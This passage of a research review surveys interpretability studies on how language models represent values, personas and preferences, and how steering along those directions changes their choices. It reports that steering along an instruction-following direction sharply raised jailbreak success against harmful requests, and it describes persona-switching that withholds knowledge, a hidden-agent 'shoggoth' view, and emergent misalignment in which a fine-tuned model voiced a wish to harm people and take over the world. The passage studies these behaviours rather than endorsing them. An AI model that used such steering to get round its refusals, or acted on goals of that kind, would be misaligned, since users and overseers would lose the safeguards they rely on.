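In the real models, the unprompted and prompted vectors for the same value had a positive cosine at every layer. Han and colleagues present the cosines in charts, but also report that the projection removed 32% to 73% of the prompted vectors' length. If these percentages measure how much shorter the vectors became, the cosines were between about 0.73 and 0.96. If they measure the length of the removed part as a share of the original, the cosines were between 0.32 and 0.73. Both ranges are far above what random directions would give.

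The researchers then steered the models along each vector and its remainder. They measured the effect with Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents rate how much they resemble the people described, on a six-point scale. They also had the models answer the questionnaire in their own words, and GPT-4o scored those answers from 0 to 10. The table shows the average change for Qwen2.5-7B across the ten values and five languages.

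| Vector added | Six-point questionnaire | Free-form answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Unprompted remainder | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted remainder | +1.62 | +0.52 |

In this model, the prompted remainder kept about three quarters of the full vector's effect on the questionnaire and the unprompted remainder kept about a quarter, but in free-form answers each kept about half. In Llama 3.1 8B, the prompted remainder also had the larger effect in free-form answers. At the same steering strength, the unprompted remainder had no effect in English (−0.03), while the prompted one raised the score by 0.35.

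The projection removes the same proportion of length from both vectors, so a larger cut does not explain why the unprompted remainder is weak. However, the prompted vectors may have been longer before the projection, and the steering formula multiplies each vector by the same number without first making their lengths equal.

There is better evidence that the shared part carries the meaning of a value. A map of the shared directions for all ten values roughly reproduced Schwartz's circle, but the unshared directions showed no such layout. The full vectors, which came from English answers, also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean.

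The same division appears among individual neurons, the small units inside each layer. Amplifying neurons aligned with the shared direction raised Qwen2.5-7B's questionnaire scores by an average of 1.44 points, compared with 0.86 for neurons specific to the prompted vector and 0.39 for those specific to the unprompted one. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, amplifying any of the three groups lowered the average score, so this result may not extend to very small models.

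### What an instruction adds

Steering with the unprompted remainder produces more varied wording than steering with the prompted remainder. Han and colleagues found that 71% of the three-word sequences in the answers were distinct with the unprompted remainder, compared with 34% with the prompted one. For achievement, answers steered with the prompted remainder often repeated "achieve", "excellence" and "goal". The most common words with the unprompted remainder were "provide", "consider" and "term", which have no particular connection with achievement. Since the unprompted remainder also had little effect on questionnaire scores, it may represent ordinary assistant prose more than any value.

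For each of ten values, Han and colleagues subtracted the unprompted vector from the prompted one. What remained seems to be largely about following instructions. The ten differences had an average cosine of 0.476 with one another, so an instruction to hold a value changes the vector in a similar way whichever value it names. We would expect this from the method, because the model was told to hold the value before every prompted answer. When an answer failed to express the value, the model often hadn't carried out the instruction, so subtracting those answers leaves a direction for compliance as well as one for the value.

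To test this, the researchers averaged the ten differences and steered the models along the resulting direction as they responded to harmful requests. A system prompt told the model to play someone who would comply, such as a notorious explosives expert. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised the success rate of these attacks from 13% to 97% on one set of requests and from 24% to 90% on another. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rates rose from 27% to 89% and from 52% to 83%. Steering also made models better at following instructions about grammatical gender in translation, which a direction that only weakened refusals would not explain. It hardly helped with tasks the models were unable to do, such as formatting output in JSON.

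When a model is told to express a value, it therefore appears to use many of the same mechanisms as when it does so unprompted, plus a more general tendency to follow instructions. That tendency could let a model adopt a value for one conversation without acquiring it as a lasting disposition. It would be a poor safeguard by itself, though, because the internal direction behind this tendency also led models to comply with requests they would otherwise have refused.

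### From descriptions to decisions

Both conditions in Han and colleagues' study involve expressing a value, so they show only indirectly how a model understands one. *BACH-V* starts from descriptions instead. It covers six open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 families, and ten values that differ from Schwartz's: patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest.

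For each value, the researchers had GPT-4o write 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated ones, then had a model explain each sentence in up to 80 words. GPT-4o scored every word of the explanations from 0 to 6 for how strongly it brought the value to mind. The researchers trained a linear probe at each layer to predict these scores and kept the layer whose probe predicted them best, usually near the middle of the network.

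The paper tests the probes on held-back explanations, stories about concrete events, and models' comments on dilemmas. In one story about curiosity, children find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. The paper reports average probe scores instead of accuracies. In all six models and for all three kinds of text, each probe generally scored text about its own value higher than text about the other values. The probes' scores for the stories also agreed closely with ratings from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

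Some of this transfer may come from the names of the values. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to use the value's name in every relevant sentence, so a probe could learn to detect the name. The diary story doesn't contain the word "curiosity", but some of the other stories do name their value. One attributes a scientist's persistence to ego rather than courage, and a probe that responded to the word "courage" would still score it highly. For the dilemmas, the researchers asked the models to analyse each text only from the perspective of human values, which encourages them to name the values involved. The probes therefore scored commentary about values instead of the reasoning behind a decision. A words-only baseline, like the one Garg used for demographic probes, would show how much these cues contribute.

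Steering gave more direct evidence of a link with decisions. In one dilemma, a student's friend from a rival country wants to discuss the conflict between their nations over dinner. Llama 3 8B chose to discuss it, but with the patriotism direction added, it chose to change the subject and emphasise the positive aspects of the student's own nation. In a story, a baker gives soldiers an extra bun because his son is in the service. Qwen3-8B judged this unrelated to patriotism until the researchers added the direction. Across the six models, steering shifted both judgements about stories and choices in dilemmas as expected.

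However, individual choices were sometimes unreliable. In a dilemma about accepting a free dessert when already full, Llama 3 8B gave the letter for accepting it but then wrote that it would politely decline. With the satiety direction subtracted, it gave the letter for declining but argued for accepting. A measure that uses only the probability of each letter would misclassify both answers.

### Why steering seemed to leave abstract judgements alone

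*BACH-V* also reports that steering had no significant effect when a model judged whether an abstract explanation was related to a value. The average probability of "related" stayed at about 50%. The researchers suggest that abstract values may act as "stable anchors", or may lie in regions of the activation space where steering has little visible effect. If abstract understanding really did resist steering while decisions did not, that would suggest the two rely on different mechanisms.

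A simpler explanation is the choice of texts. The researchers removed the stories and dilemmas on which a model was already close to certain, but most of the abstract explanations were plainly about a value or plainly about something else. Suppose steering multiplies the odds of a "yes" by 2.7. An answer with a probability of 50% rises to 73%. An answer at 99% rises only to 99.6%, and one at 1% only to 2.7%, so their average rises from 50% to about 51%. The same steering would therefore have a large effect on the selected stories and dilemmas and almost none on the explanations. The researchers note that steering mainly affects intermediate cases.

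A fair comparison would include abstract statements on which the model's judgement is uncertain, such as "keeping a promise to a dishonest person is part of integrity". In the judgements about stories, though, adding the patriotism direction did change whether Qwen3-8B recognised patriotism in the baker's gift. Directions learned from descriptions therefore affected what models recognised as well as what they chose.

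### Traits that a model describes and traits it enacts

Research on personality also finds links between described and enacted traits. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, looked for the five standard personality traits in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. For each trait, they used 500 pairs of written reactions. Each pair gave two reactions to the same situation, one high in the trait and one low. They searched a sparse autoencoder for components that were active much more often on one kind of reaction than on the other. The component they chose for conscientiousness was active on 347 of the conscientious reactions and 31 of the others. After rewording, it was active on 349 and 20, so the component did not depend on particular phrases.

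The researchers then steered along these components while the model advised users on everyday situations. The model favoured the extraverted option in 45% of answers without steering, 66% when steered towards extraversion and 40% when steered away from it. For openness, the figures differed little, at 52%, 54% and 52%. The researchers had selected the components partly for their effects on the model's writing, because components that responded similarly to text the model read could affect its writing very differently. Each trait therefore has at least one component that both responds to descriptions and affects behaviour, but many components may do only the first.

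Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, worked in reverse, from acting to reading. They had Qwen2.5-7B play fictional characters at either end of 385 trait scales, such as joyful to miserable. For each scale, they subtracted the average activations at one end from those at the other to get a direction. The similarities among these directions closely matched those that people perceive among the traits (r = 0.77).

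Geng and colleagues tested whether these directions could also be used to read personality by running quoted lines from 256 other characters through the model and comparing the readings with volunteers' ratings. The median character's correlation was 0.33 across all the scales and 0.40 across the 195 scales on which the model's layout best matched people's. They checked this by shuffling the traits, but some of the agreement could still come from a profile typical of fictional characters in general, which shuffling the characters would test.

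The probe scored Little John as cold and self-interested because of his blunt lines, although people rated him as a warm companion. Directions derived from acting therefore seem to track the personality that a speaker's words present, which may differ from the character's deeper disposition. This fits the present-speaker directions that Sofroniew and colleagues found for emotions, because the model is the speaker when it plays a cunning character and the character is the speaker in a quoted line. The result doesn't show that the same directions represent the traits of someone a text only describes. Geng and colleagues also did not test whether the directions affect behaviour.

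Behavioural tests suggest that models can mostly act on a value they understand when asked to. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested whether models could pick the action that best reflected a value, and whether they could act as someone who held it. Models did slightly but consistently worse on the second task, with a drop of up to 6.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This small gap could arise if models use the same internal directions for both tasks, or if they use two separate mechanisms that both work well.

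Other experiments show that describing an attribute and enacting it can involve different activations. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses 168 pairs of answers to derive a direction in Qwen3-14B for the difference between the two. In one pair, the first answer explains in English why the moon looks bright and mentions Spanish culture, while the second gives the same explanation in Spanish. These two answers also differ in language, so the direction may partly track style, although the pairs cover 14 attributes.

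*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compares a model's activations on conversations that contain its own replies with its activations on conversations that contain another model's. The model represented its uncertainty about the next word along nearly perpendicular directions in the two cases. This shows that a model can encode a property differently depending on whether it wrote the text, although uncertainty is very different from a value. A direction for a value found using other writers' descriptions might therefore miss part of how the model encodes that value when it acts.

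### When steering forces a link

*BACH-V* shows that steering a model along a direction learned from descriptions also changes its decisions, so the layers that produce those decisions are sensitive to the direction. This suggests that the model uses the same internal mechanisms to understand a value and to act on it, but the direction may play little part when the model decides without steering.

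Steering can also change a choice without giving the model anything like a motive. In the dinner dilemma, one option mentions emphasising the nation's positive aspects. A direction that only made patriotic content more likely would favour this option, just as it might make the model mention flags in a story. One could check this by asking the steered model which option a patriot would reject. If the direction only promotes patriotic content, the model should wrongly name the patriotic option. If the model answers correctly while its own choice still changes, the direction is acting more like a value.

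Strong interventions can damage a model's answers as well as change them. Zhang, Wang and Su also tried steering with a simple difference between average activations. For neuroticism, this raised the trait score from 0.21 to 0.93, but only 14% of the answers were coherent and followed the instructions. Han and colleagues limited this problem by choosing steering strengths that lowered a model's score on a general-knowledge test by less than five points. This makes the answers easier to interpret, but the steered activations may still be ones the model would not reach without steering.

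As in the dashboard study, the best direction for reading a concept is often not the best for steering. Han and colleagues' linear probes detected expressed values very well, scoring about 0.95 out of 1. But in Qwen2.5-7B, the unprompted probe directions raised questionnaire scores by 1.72 points, compared with 2.41 for the value vectors at the same setting. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a similar gap in every model it tests. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025), two layers of a Qwen model were equally good for detecting empathy, but steering succeeded 75% of the time at one and 58% at the other. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) finds that directions for detecting empathy change behaviour only partially, at most.

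These results mean that "the same direction" is at best an approximation. The machinery could still be shared, since two different directions can overlap and a concept may occupy several dimensions. In *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026), intervening on neurons selected for responding to questionnaire descriptions of traits shifted probe readings by up to about 80%. But an intervention can change a reading simply by altering the activations the probe uses, so evidence about action has to come from what the model writes or chooses.

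Value vectors built from answers are also ambiguous because a model processes its own earlier text as it writes. Averaging over a whole answer therefore mixes what causes the model to express a value with its recognition of the value in what it has already written. Han and colleagues tried using only the first five tokens of each answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, an unprompted vector built this way lowered the score by 0.12, while one built from all the tokens raised it by 1.42. In Qwen2.5-7B, the early tokens kept most of the effect (2.10 out of 2.43). Much of Llama's all-token vector may come from text the model has already written, or its opening words may be too formulaic to carry the value.

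A better test of whether a model ordinarily uses a direction would be to remove it and see whether the model still makes the decisions it would otherwise have made. If the model still made honest choices without its honesty direction, that direction would be at most one of several ways it produces them. If those choices changed but the model's general competence did not, there would be a much stronger case that the model uses the same direction to understand honesty and to act on it.

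### Holding a value and serving someone who holds it

Han and colleagues' prompts are a poor stand-in for serving another person's values, because they tell the model that it holds the value or ask it to answer as if it did. In both cases the value comes from the context and need not belong to the model. But a model told "You value Tradition" has a reason to recommend a traditional burial even to the client who wants a cremation with a jazz band. Merely knowing the first family's values would not give it that reason. A prompted value is closer to a temporary persona, and whether personas change a model's underlying preferences is a separate question.

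The unprompted condition may come closer to showing how the model helps users pursue their own values. A person who asks how to increase a salary presumably wants to get ahead, and the assistant's answer expresses achievement because it helps with that. Some of what Han and colleagues call the model's intrinsic values may therefore be the users' values, expressed through good advice. If so, the overlap they found would partly be between helping someone with a value and acting as someone who holds it. That would be interesting for the question of separation, but their design can't distinguish it from an overlap with the model's own values.

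Neither study includes a condition in which a model describes one person's values while acting on different ones. A new experiment could add this condition with fairly small changes to the prompts. The system prompt would assign one value to the model and another to its client, for example "You value Security. Your client values Stimulation." The model would then predict which of two holidays the client would choose and say which it would choose itself. The researchers would vary the two values independently.

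The researchers could then build one vector from differences in the client's value and another from differences in the model's, and steer the model with each. Suppose that adding the model's security vector made it 20 percentage points more likely to choose the quiet holiday for itself. If its prediction that the client would choose that holiday rose by nearly as much, the vector would not distinguish the model's value from the client's. If the prediction hardly changed, the model would be using separate representations of the two values. As with scripted dialogues, the researchers would then need to repeat the experiment with values that a model had acquired in training.

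## Do the assistant and the other characters a model plays share one set of preferences?

A prompt that tells a model it values security, or that it is an explosives expert, gives it a temporary character. If the Assistant is one of many characters the model can play, the Assistant's preferences may have no effect while the model plays another. If a single agent plays every character, that agent's own preferences should persist whichever character it is playing.

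### One character among many, or one agent in many masks

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the first picture, in which the model represents what the Assistant wants much as it represents what people in a story want. Users of the finished system mostly deal with that one character. In the purest version, the network resembles an operating system that runs characters and has no goals of its own.

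Marks and colleagues credit the idea to several earlier writers, including one who uses the name janus. A comment on the forum post *llms cannot usefully be moral patients* quotes the 2022 essay *Simulators*, in which janus looks for a word for something that roleplays "minus the implication that someone is behind the mask".

In the opposite view, the network itself is an agent with its own goals. It plays the Assistant because doing so serves those goals, and it could stop. People who hold this view often call the network a shoggoth, after a fictional alien creature. Marks and colleagues are unsure how close real models come to either extreme.

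On an intermediate view, a simple mechanism called the router chooses which character the model plays. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, both characters are honest, but the system still withholds what it knows. The disposition to withhold is in the choice of character, so a researcher who studied only the characters would miss it.

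These views suggest different results if a researcher finds a direction that predicts the Assistant's choices, then measures it while the model plays a villain.

| Picture | Where the preferences are | What the Assistant's direction predicts under the villain |
|---|---|---|
| Characters with separate preferences | In a different representation for each character | Little or nothing |
| Characters with shared machinery | In one representation, with content that depends on the character | The villain's choices |
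| One agent behind every character | In a fixed set that persists through every role | The Assistant's choices, if the agent's goals resemble the Assistant's |
| A router | Partly in the mechanism that selects the character | Nothing definite |

There is some behavioural evidence that the Assistant's preferences also affect what the model writes for other characters. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant working out the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off at "it came up", and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the message, including ones with the sides swapped, the model generally favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer. Before post-training,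 the same model gave each side a probability of about 50%.

The user says the words after "it came up", and the result of a fair coin flip shouldn't depend on anyone's preferences. Marks and colleagues point out that an agent behind the characters the model plays would explain the result if its preferences matched the Assistant's. The result would also make sense if post-training strengthens the Assistant's traits in everything the model writes. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to look at how the model represents preferences when it plays another character.

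### From choices to utilities

Gilg and colleagues tested two open models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's much larger Qwen-3.5-122B. They collected 6,000 tasks from five sources: real chatbot requests, simple instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and prompts that put pressure on a model's principles. Each model saw two tasks at a time, chose one and carried it out.

Six thousand tasks make about 18 million pairs, so the researchers could test only a small fraction. An algorithm picked the most informative comparisons by pairing tasks that had similar scores so far and had appeared in few pairs. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier write-up of the project, used about 15 comparisons per task.

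The researchers then gave each task a number, its utility, chosen so that the differences between utilities fit the choices as well as possible:

P(the model chooses A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

Here μ_A and μ_B are the two utilities, and Φ converts their difference into a probability using the bell curve. Two tasks with equal utilities each have a 50% chance of being chosen, while a task one unit ahead has an 84% chance and a task two units ahead has a 98% chance. In the earlier write-up, utilities from three repeat runs correlated with the originals at 0.94, so the ranking is stable. Gemma's Assistant strongly favoured mathematics and fiction and strongly avoided harmful requests.

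### Training the preference vector

Next, the researchers showed the model each task by itself and recorded an activation at the end of the user's message. They fitted a linear probe to predict the task's utility, or how much the model tends to favour it, from that activation. The probe's direction is the preference vector. Each prompt contains only one task, so the probe can't be detecting which of two options the model chose. On tasks not used to fit the probe, its predictions correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

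The subject of a task could account for much of this, because Gemma tends to pick mathematics and a probe could predict that choice just by detecting the subject. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that summarises a text as a list of numbers. This baseline predicted the utilities less well, and the gap widened when they tested both probes on topics left out of training. But the size of the gap depends on the encoder. The earlier write-up used a very small one, and when a reader objected, a larger encoder did almost as well as a probe on Gemma before post-training. Much of what the Assistant prefers evidently follows from a task's subject.

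Stronger evidence comes from prompts that change the model's preference but not the task. For example, the researchers told the model "You hate cheese" and gave it a mathematics problem about cheese, which set the instruction against its usual liking for mathematics. Across eight such subjects, changes in the probe's reading correlated at 0.86 with changes in how often the model chose the task. In another test, the researchers used a ten-sentence biography as the prompt and varied only one sentence. For example, one version said "You are fascinated by TED talks on AI", and another called them painfully dull. The researchers then compared how much the favourable sentence raised the probe's reading for each of 50 tasks. The reading rose most for the matching task in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

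### The same direction under an evil character

One test used a character called Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake and finds constructive work disgusting. Gilg and colleagues paired about 500 harmful requests with harmless rewrites, supplied the text of the assistant's turn themselves, and read the preference vector at the end of that turn. The harmless versions scored 4.52 higher when Gemma played the Assistant, but the harmful ones scored 1.15 higher when it played Damien Kross. The text-encoder probe's scores did not reverse, so adding words about cruelty to the prompt does not by itself explain the reversal.

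This reversal occurred only in Gemma and only at the assistant's turn. At the end of the user's message in both models, and at the assistant's turn in Qwen, the evil character narrowed the gap between harmless and harmful requests but did not reverse it. At the end of the user's message, the text encoder was better than the preference vector at telling the two kinds of request apart.

The vector also distinguishes true claims from false ones, although the researchers trained it only on choices between tasks. When Gemma played the Assistant, true claims scored 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones at the end of the user's message. When the prompt described a compulsive liar who was disgusted by accuracy, false claims scored 1.84 standard deviations higher. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, cite a similar finding by Lampinen and colleagues, in which a direction representing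 whether a claim is true also depended on the character the model was playing.

Beckmann and Butlin interpret the probe as tracking what the current persona prefers. They note that one might instead have expected the model to form its own judgements and the persona only to filter how it expresses them. Both co-wrote the preference study with two others, so this is not an independent assessment. The full results are also less clear-cut than their summary, in which the vector responds strongly to phishing under the evil persona.

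### How well the vector transfers

Gilg and colleagues tested whether one probe could predict several characters' choices. They picked six characters with clearly different preferences. Besides Damien Kross, these were a mathematician who wants problems with definite answers, a strategist who wants influence, a contrarian who wants whatever others would pass over, a slacker who wants the least effort, and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. The researchers measured each character's utilities anew, then applied the Assistant's probe to the model's activations on the same tasks while it played that character.

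The probe needs to beat a baseline, the correlation between the Assistant's utilities and the character's. A probe that tracked only the Assistant's preferences, whichever character the model was playing, would score about that much. For the evil character, the baseline was −0.146, because he tends to like what the Assistant avoids, and the probe scored 0.243. The probe therefore tracked the change of character to some extent, but a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in his preferences.

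The result also depends on details of the method. The earlier write-up tested a villain with the same name and tastes, and the Assistant's probe scored −0.16 on his preferences. A probe trained on a different villain scored 0.68, so his preferences were readable, but not with the Assistant's probe.

Probes trained on one of the seven characters (the Assistant included) and tested on another beat the baseline in all 42 train-test pairings, with an average correlation of about 0.44. The slacker's probe predicted its own character's choices better than any other probe did, but it was the worst at predicting the other characters' choices. This may be because a probe can predict a slacker's choices from how much work a task involves, which would be little help in predicting a mathematician's choices. Training on a mixture of characters should discourage such shortcuts. With the number of training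 tasks held at 2,000, drawing them from four characters instead of one raised the average correlation from 0.49 to 0.71.

The seven probes predicted one another's characters far better than the angles between their weights would suggest. The weights had an average cosine of only 0.09, compared with about 0.014 typically for random directions in Gemma's 5,376-dimensional space. Taken alone, that low average would suggest nearly separate representations, but Gilg and colleagues explain that probes with quite different weights can read the same information when many of the numbers in an activation vary together.

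The characters so far were all created by prompts. The researchers also tested versions of the small model Llama-3.1-8B that other developers had fine-tuned to play particular characters. The Assistant's probe beat the baseline for all eleven characters, including one trained to hide malice in helpful-sounding advice (0.25 against −0.14), though they picked the best of five layers for each. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, the probes barely transferred between the sadist and the Assistant. The Assistant's probe scored −0.10 on the sadist and the sadist's probe scored 0.05 on the Assistant, although each probe predicted its own character well (0.94 and 0.71).

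A prompt may therefore give new content to mechanisms the model already has, while some fine-tuning creates preferences that are at least partly separate. Model size could also explain the difference, since Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model might have to represent different characters' preferences in the same space. They first described the representation as "largely shared across personas", but in a later version they claim only that some preference information transfers.

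### Steering choices in Gemma

To test whether the vector affects choices, the researchers added it to the activations on the words of one task and subtracted it from the activations on the words of the other. They did this at layer 23 of Gemma. When the model played Damien Kross, the probability that it chose a given task ranged from 6% when they steered against the task to 94% when they steered towards it. The other characters responded similarly. When the researchers steered on only one of the two tasks, the range for Damien Kross was 26% to 72%.

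In the earlier write-up, steering shifted choices by only about 17%, on pairs where the model was already undecided. The direction used there came from layer 31, and later experiments found that steering works best between layers 17 and 26. The researchers found no comparable effect in Qwen at any of six layers, though they tried only ten pairs. The evidence that the vector can control choices therefore comes from a single model, even though the probe predicts Qwen's choices better than Gemma's.

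Gilg and colleagues also ran the removal test that the studies of value directions lacked. They deleted the preference vector's direction from Gemma's activations while it chose between tasks, and 98% to 99% of its choices stayed the same. Deleting a random direction changed more choices. Gemma evidently does not need this direction to choose, perhaps because many others carry the same information. A second direction, found after removing the first, predicted the characters' preferences nearly as well (a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58). Deleting one direction out of 5,376 may also be too small a change to reveal much.

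### Preference, obedience or attention

An instruction to play a character tells the model what to like, so the vector could represent obedience to that instruction rather than liking. If so, adding it should make Damien Kross more cruel whichever task the researchers steer towards. But when they added it on a harmless task, he chose that task, against his instructions. Steering still worked when they moved the description of Damien Kross to an earlier message, with a range of 10% to 90%. The probe's training also included no persona prompt for the model to obey. Gilg and colleagues think these results count against a simple compliance explanation, though they do not rule out every explanation based on following instructions.

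A reader of the earlier write-up suggested that the direction might only mark whatever is likely to come up next in the model's answer. The author replied that the probe reads one task at a time, when the model has no choice to make. This answers the objection for the probe's readings but not for steering, because adding a vector to the words of a task might just make the task more prominent.

A later experiment makes this less likely. The researchers gave Gemma long business requests, some with a hidden ethical problem, such as an executive tipping off a friend about an acquisition. Matching versions had a routine detail in place of the problem, and Gemma raised no concerns about them. When the researchers subtracted the vector on the routine detail, Gemma invented an ethical problem 49% of the time, compared with 2% when they subtracted it on neutral words elsewhere in the request. Making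 the detail less prominent should have made it easier to overlook. An unfavourable evaluation of the detail would better explain the invented problems.

### Is there a common preference underneath?

If the Assistant's preferences persisted under every role, a probe trained on one character and applied to another should err towards the Assistant's preferences. Gilg and colleagues tested this with each pair of characters. After controlling for the true preferences of the character the probe was applied to, they found that its predictions still resembled the preferences of the character it was trained on (0.67), and resembled the Assistant's much less (0.29). When they controlled for both characters' preferences, the mathematician's preferences explained the most of what remained, followed by the Assistant's, which explained about as much as Aura's and the strategist's. So no single character's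 preferences seem to underlie those of the others.

This is evidence against the view that the Assistant is playing every other character, but it barely counts against the shoggoth view, in which an agent with alien goals plays them all. Such an agent might not care whether it writes a poem or solves an equation, so its preferences would not appear in rankings of ordinary tasks. If it played every part faithfully, it would also make the choices each character would make, and a linear probe trained on those choices would find only the character's preferences. The view that the network has no goals of its own explains the results more simply, but this experiment can't prove it.

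In one case, the Assistant did appear while the model was meant to be playing another character. Asked in the role of Damien Kross what makes a meaningful life, Gemma declined to play a sadist, said it was a harmless AI assistant, and recommended connection, growth and contribution. With the preference vector added throughout, it answered as Kross and praised betrayal and screams. Gilg and colleagues interpret this as the vector strengthening the active character against a competing one trained to refuse. The same steering did not make the ordinary Assistant evil, but it raised the Assistant's compliance with harmful requests from zero to 65%, as one might expect if the vector made whatever it was considering seem worth doing.

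### How a character's wants become the model's choices

The simplest interpretation of the Gemma results is that the vector represents "good according to whoever is speaking". Its meaning depends on who currently has that role, as with the present-speaker directions for emotions. Other parts of the network, together with the prompt, determine which tasks score highly along the vector, so a developer could change the Assistant's preferences a great deal without changing the vector.

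To play Damien Kross, Gemma has to work out what a cruel man would choose, which it can do only because it learned about cruel people from its training text. This is ordinary knowledge about values. Once Gemma plays the part, the same information appears along a direction that can control its choices. The earlier write-up reports an early form of this before post-training. A probe on the untuned Gemma predicted the Assistant's utilities on unfamiliar topics with a correlation of 0.63, although a model trained only on prediction hardly has settled preferences. The write-up considers two explanations. Models may learn from text to represent what their current role values, and reuse this for each new role. Alternatively, the probe may be reading complex descriptions of tasks, which merely correlate with preferences until post-training puts them to use.

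If the first explanation is right, a model can turn its knowledge of someone's values into a motive just by speaking as that person. This need not be dangerous when the person is a fictional character. For an assistant, it matters whether the same thing happens when the model only describes someone's wishes or helps fulfil them.

### When the user likes what the Assistant does not

Gilg and colleagues tested characters the model plays, not people it describes or serves. In their prompts, "You hate cheese" always describes the role the model is playing. The most relevant experiment would be to read the preference vector while the Assistant considers an option that the user likes and the Assistant does not.

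*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) comes close to addressing this question. Its experiments derived a direction for good and bad states from first-person passages, then used steering to attach one of those states to a zone during someone's visit. The model's later choices followed the state attached to the zone, largely regardless of who had visited. The paper describes this as an incomplete first test and leaves open whether any such representation belongs to the model alone. The model may also have been learning from others' experiences, since a place that was bad for someone else is often worth avoiding oneself. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes a related test, which would change a model's persona and check whether its apparent pleasure and displeasure change too. Like the preference study, this test would compare characters the model plays.

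The simplest version of the missing experiment would change one word in an existing prompt. Gemma has no separate system prompt, so "You adore cheese" already appears in the user's message. Changing "You" to "I", with the task kept the same, would make the sentence describe the user instead of the model's role. If the preference vector rose equally in both cases, it would be tracking whether anyone in the conversation liked cheese, rather than what the current speaker liked.

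A fuller version would vary both parties' preferences. The tasks should be harmless, because the Assistant's least favourite tasks are mostly harmful ones, and a user who loves those would mainly trigger refusals. Suppose the vector gave these readings:

| | The Assistant favours the task | The Assistant does not favour it |
|---|---|---|
| The user loves the task | 3 | −1 |
| The user hates the task | 1 | −3 |

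Changing the Assistant's preference moves the reading by 4, and changing the user's moves it by 2. This suggests that the user's preferences also affect the direction associated with the model's own choices. But the effect could come from helpfulness, because a helpful assistant has a reason to favour a task that its user loves.

The researcher could separate helpfulness from confusion by adding a stranger whose wishes give the Assistant no reason to act ("My neighbour adores cheese, but I can't stand it"). The researcher could also ask the model to predict the user's choice, to choose for the user, and to choose for itself when the result doesn't affect the user. A helpful assistant's own preference should follow the user's when it chooses for the user, but not in the other two cases. If the stranger's tastes raised the reading as much as the user's did, the model would be confusing what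 people like with what it has reason to choose.

The transfer test could also be applied to users. A researcher would ask the model which of two tasks a described user would choose, calculate the user's utilities from many such answers, and check whether the Assistant's probe predicts those utilities from activations recorded while the model answers. The baseline would again be the correlation between the user's utilities and the Assistant's. A score near zero would not by itself show that the two are represented separately, because Gemma has at least one other direction that predicts preferences nearly as well as the probe's. The researcher would also have to train a probe on the user's utilities and check whether it predicts the Assistant's.

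Steering would then test the causal roles, as in the experiment on holidays proposed for value vectors. The researcher would add the vector on the words of one task and ask the model which task it would rather do and which the user would enjoy more. If both answers changed, the researcher could repeat the test with a prompt that explicitly stated the user's tastes. If the steered model's answer about the user contradicted that statement, the model's own preference would be overriding the information in the prompt.

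## Can a model's conduct change while its knowledge of what people want stays the same?

Steering pushes a model in one direction while it answers. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it is another way to test whether a model's knowledge of human values and its own dispositions depend on the same mechanisms. If training can make a well-behaved assistant harmful without removing its knowledge of what people want, the mechanisms must differ at least in part.

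### What a dissociation can prove

Neuropsychologists reason this way about brain injuries. A patient who can no longer recognise faces but still recognises objects shows a single dissociation. If another patient recognises faces but not objects, the two cases together make a double dissociation.

A single dissociation is weak evidence that two abilities rely on separate stores of information, because one ability may be easier to damage than the other. Suppose a model has one store of information about human values, with a strength of 10. It needs a strength of 6 to behave well, but only 2 to answer questions about what people approve of. Training that lowers the strength to 4 would ruin its conduct and leave its answers intact, even though both rely on the same store. No change in strength could ruin its answers and leave its conduct intact, because any strength that is enough for good conduct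 is also enough for the questions.

A double dissociation rules out this explanation, but it would not show that the model has two stores. One store might feed the model's answers through one pathway and its choices through another, so damage to either pathway would impair only the answers or only the choices.

Testing what a language model knows usually means asking it questions, and answering them is itself conduct. A model that has become prone to misleading people may give false answers about what they approve of even though it knows the right ones. Correct answers after harmful training are therefore more informative than wrong ones.

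### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of code with security flaws. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) recounts that the model then expressed a willingness to harm and kill people, and a goal of taking over the world, in answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it by fine-tuning models on wrong trivia answers and on bad advice about medicine, sport and money.

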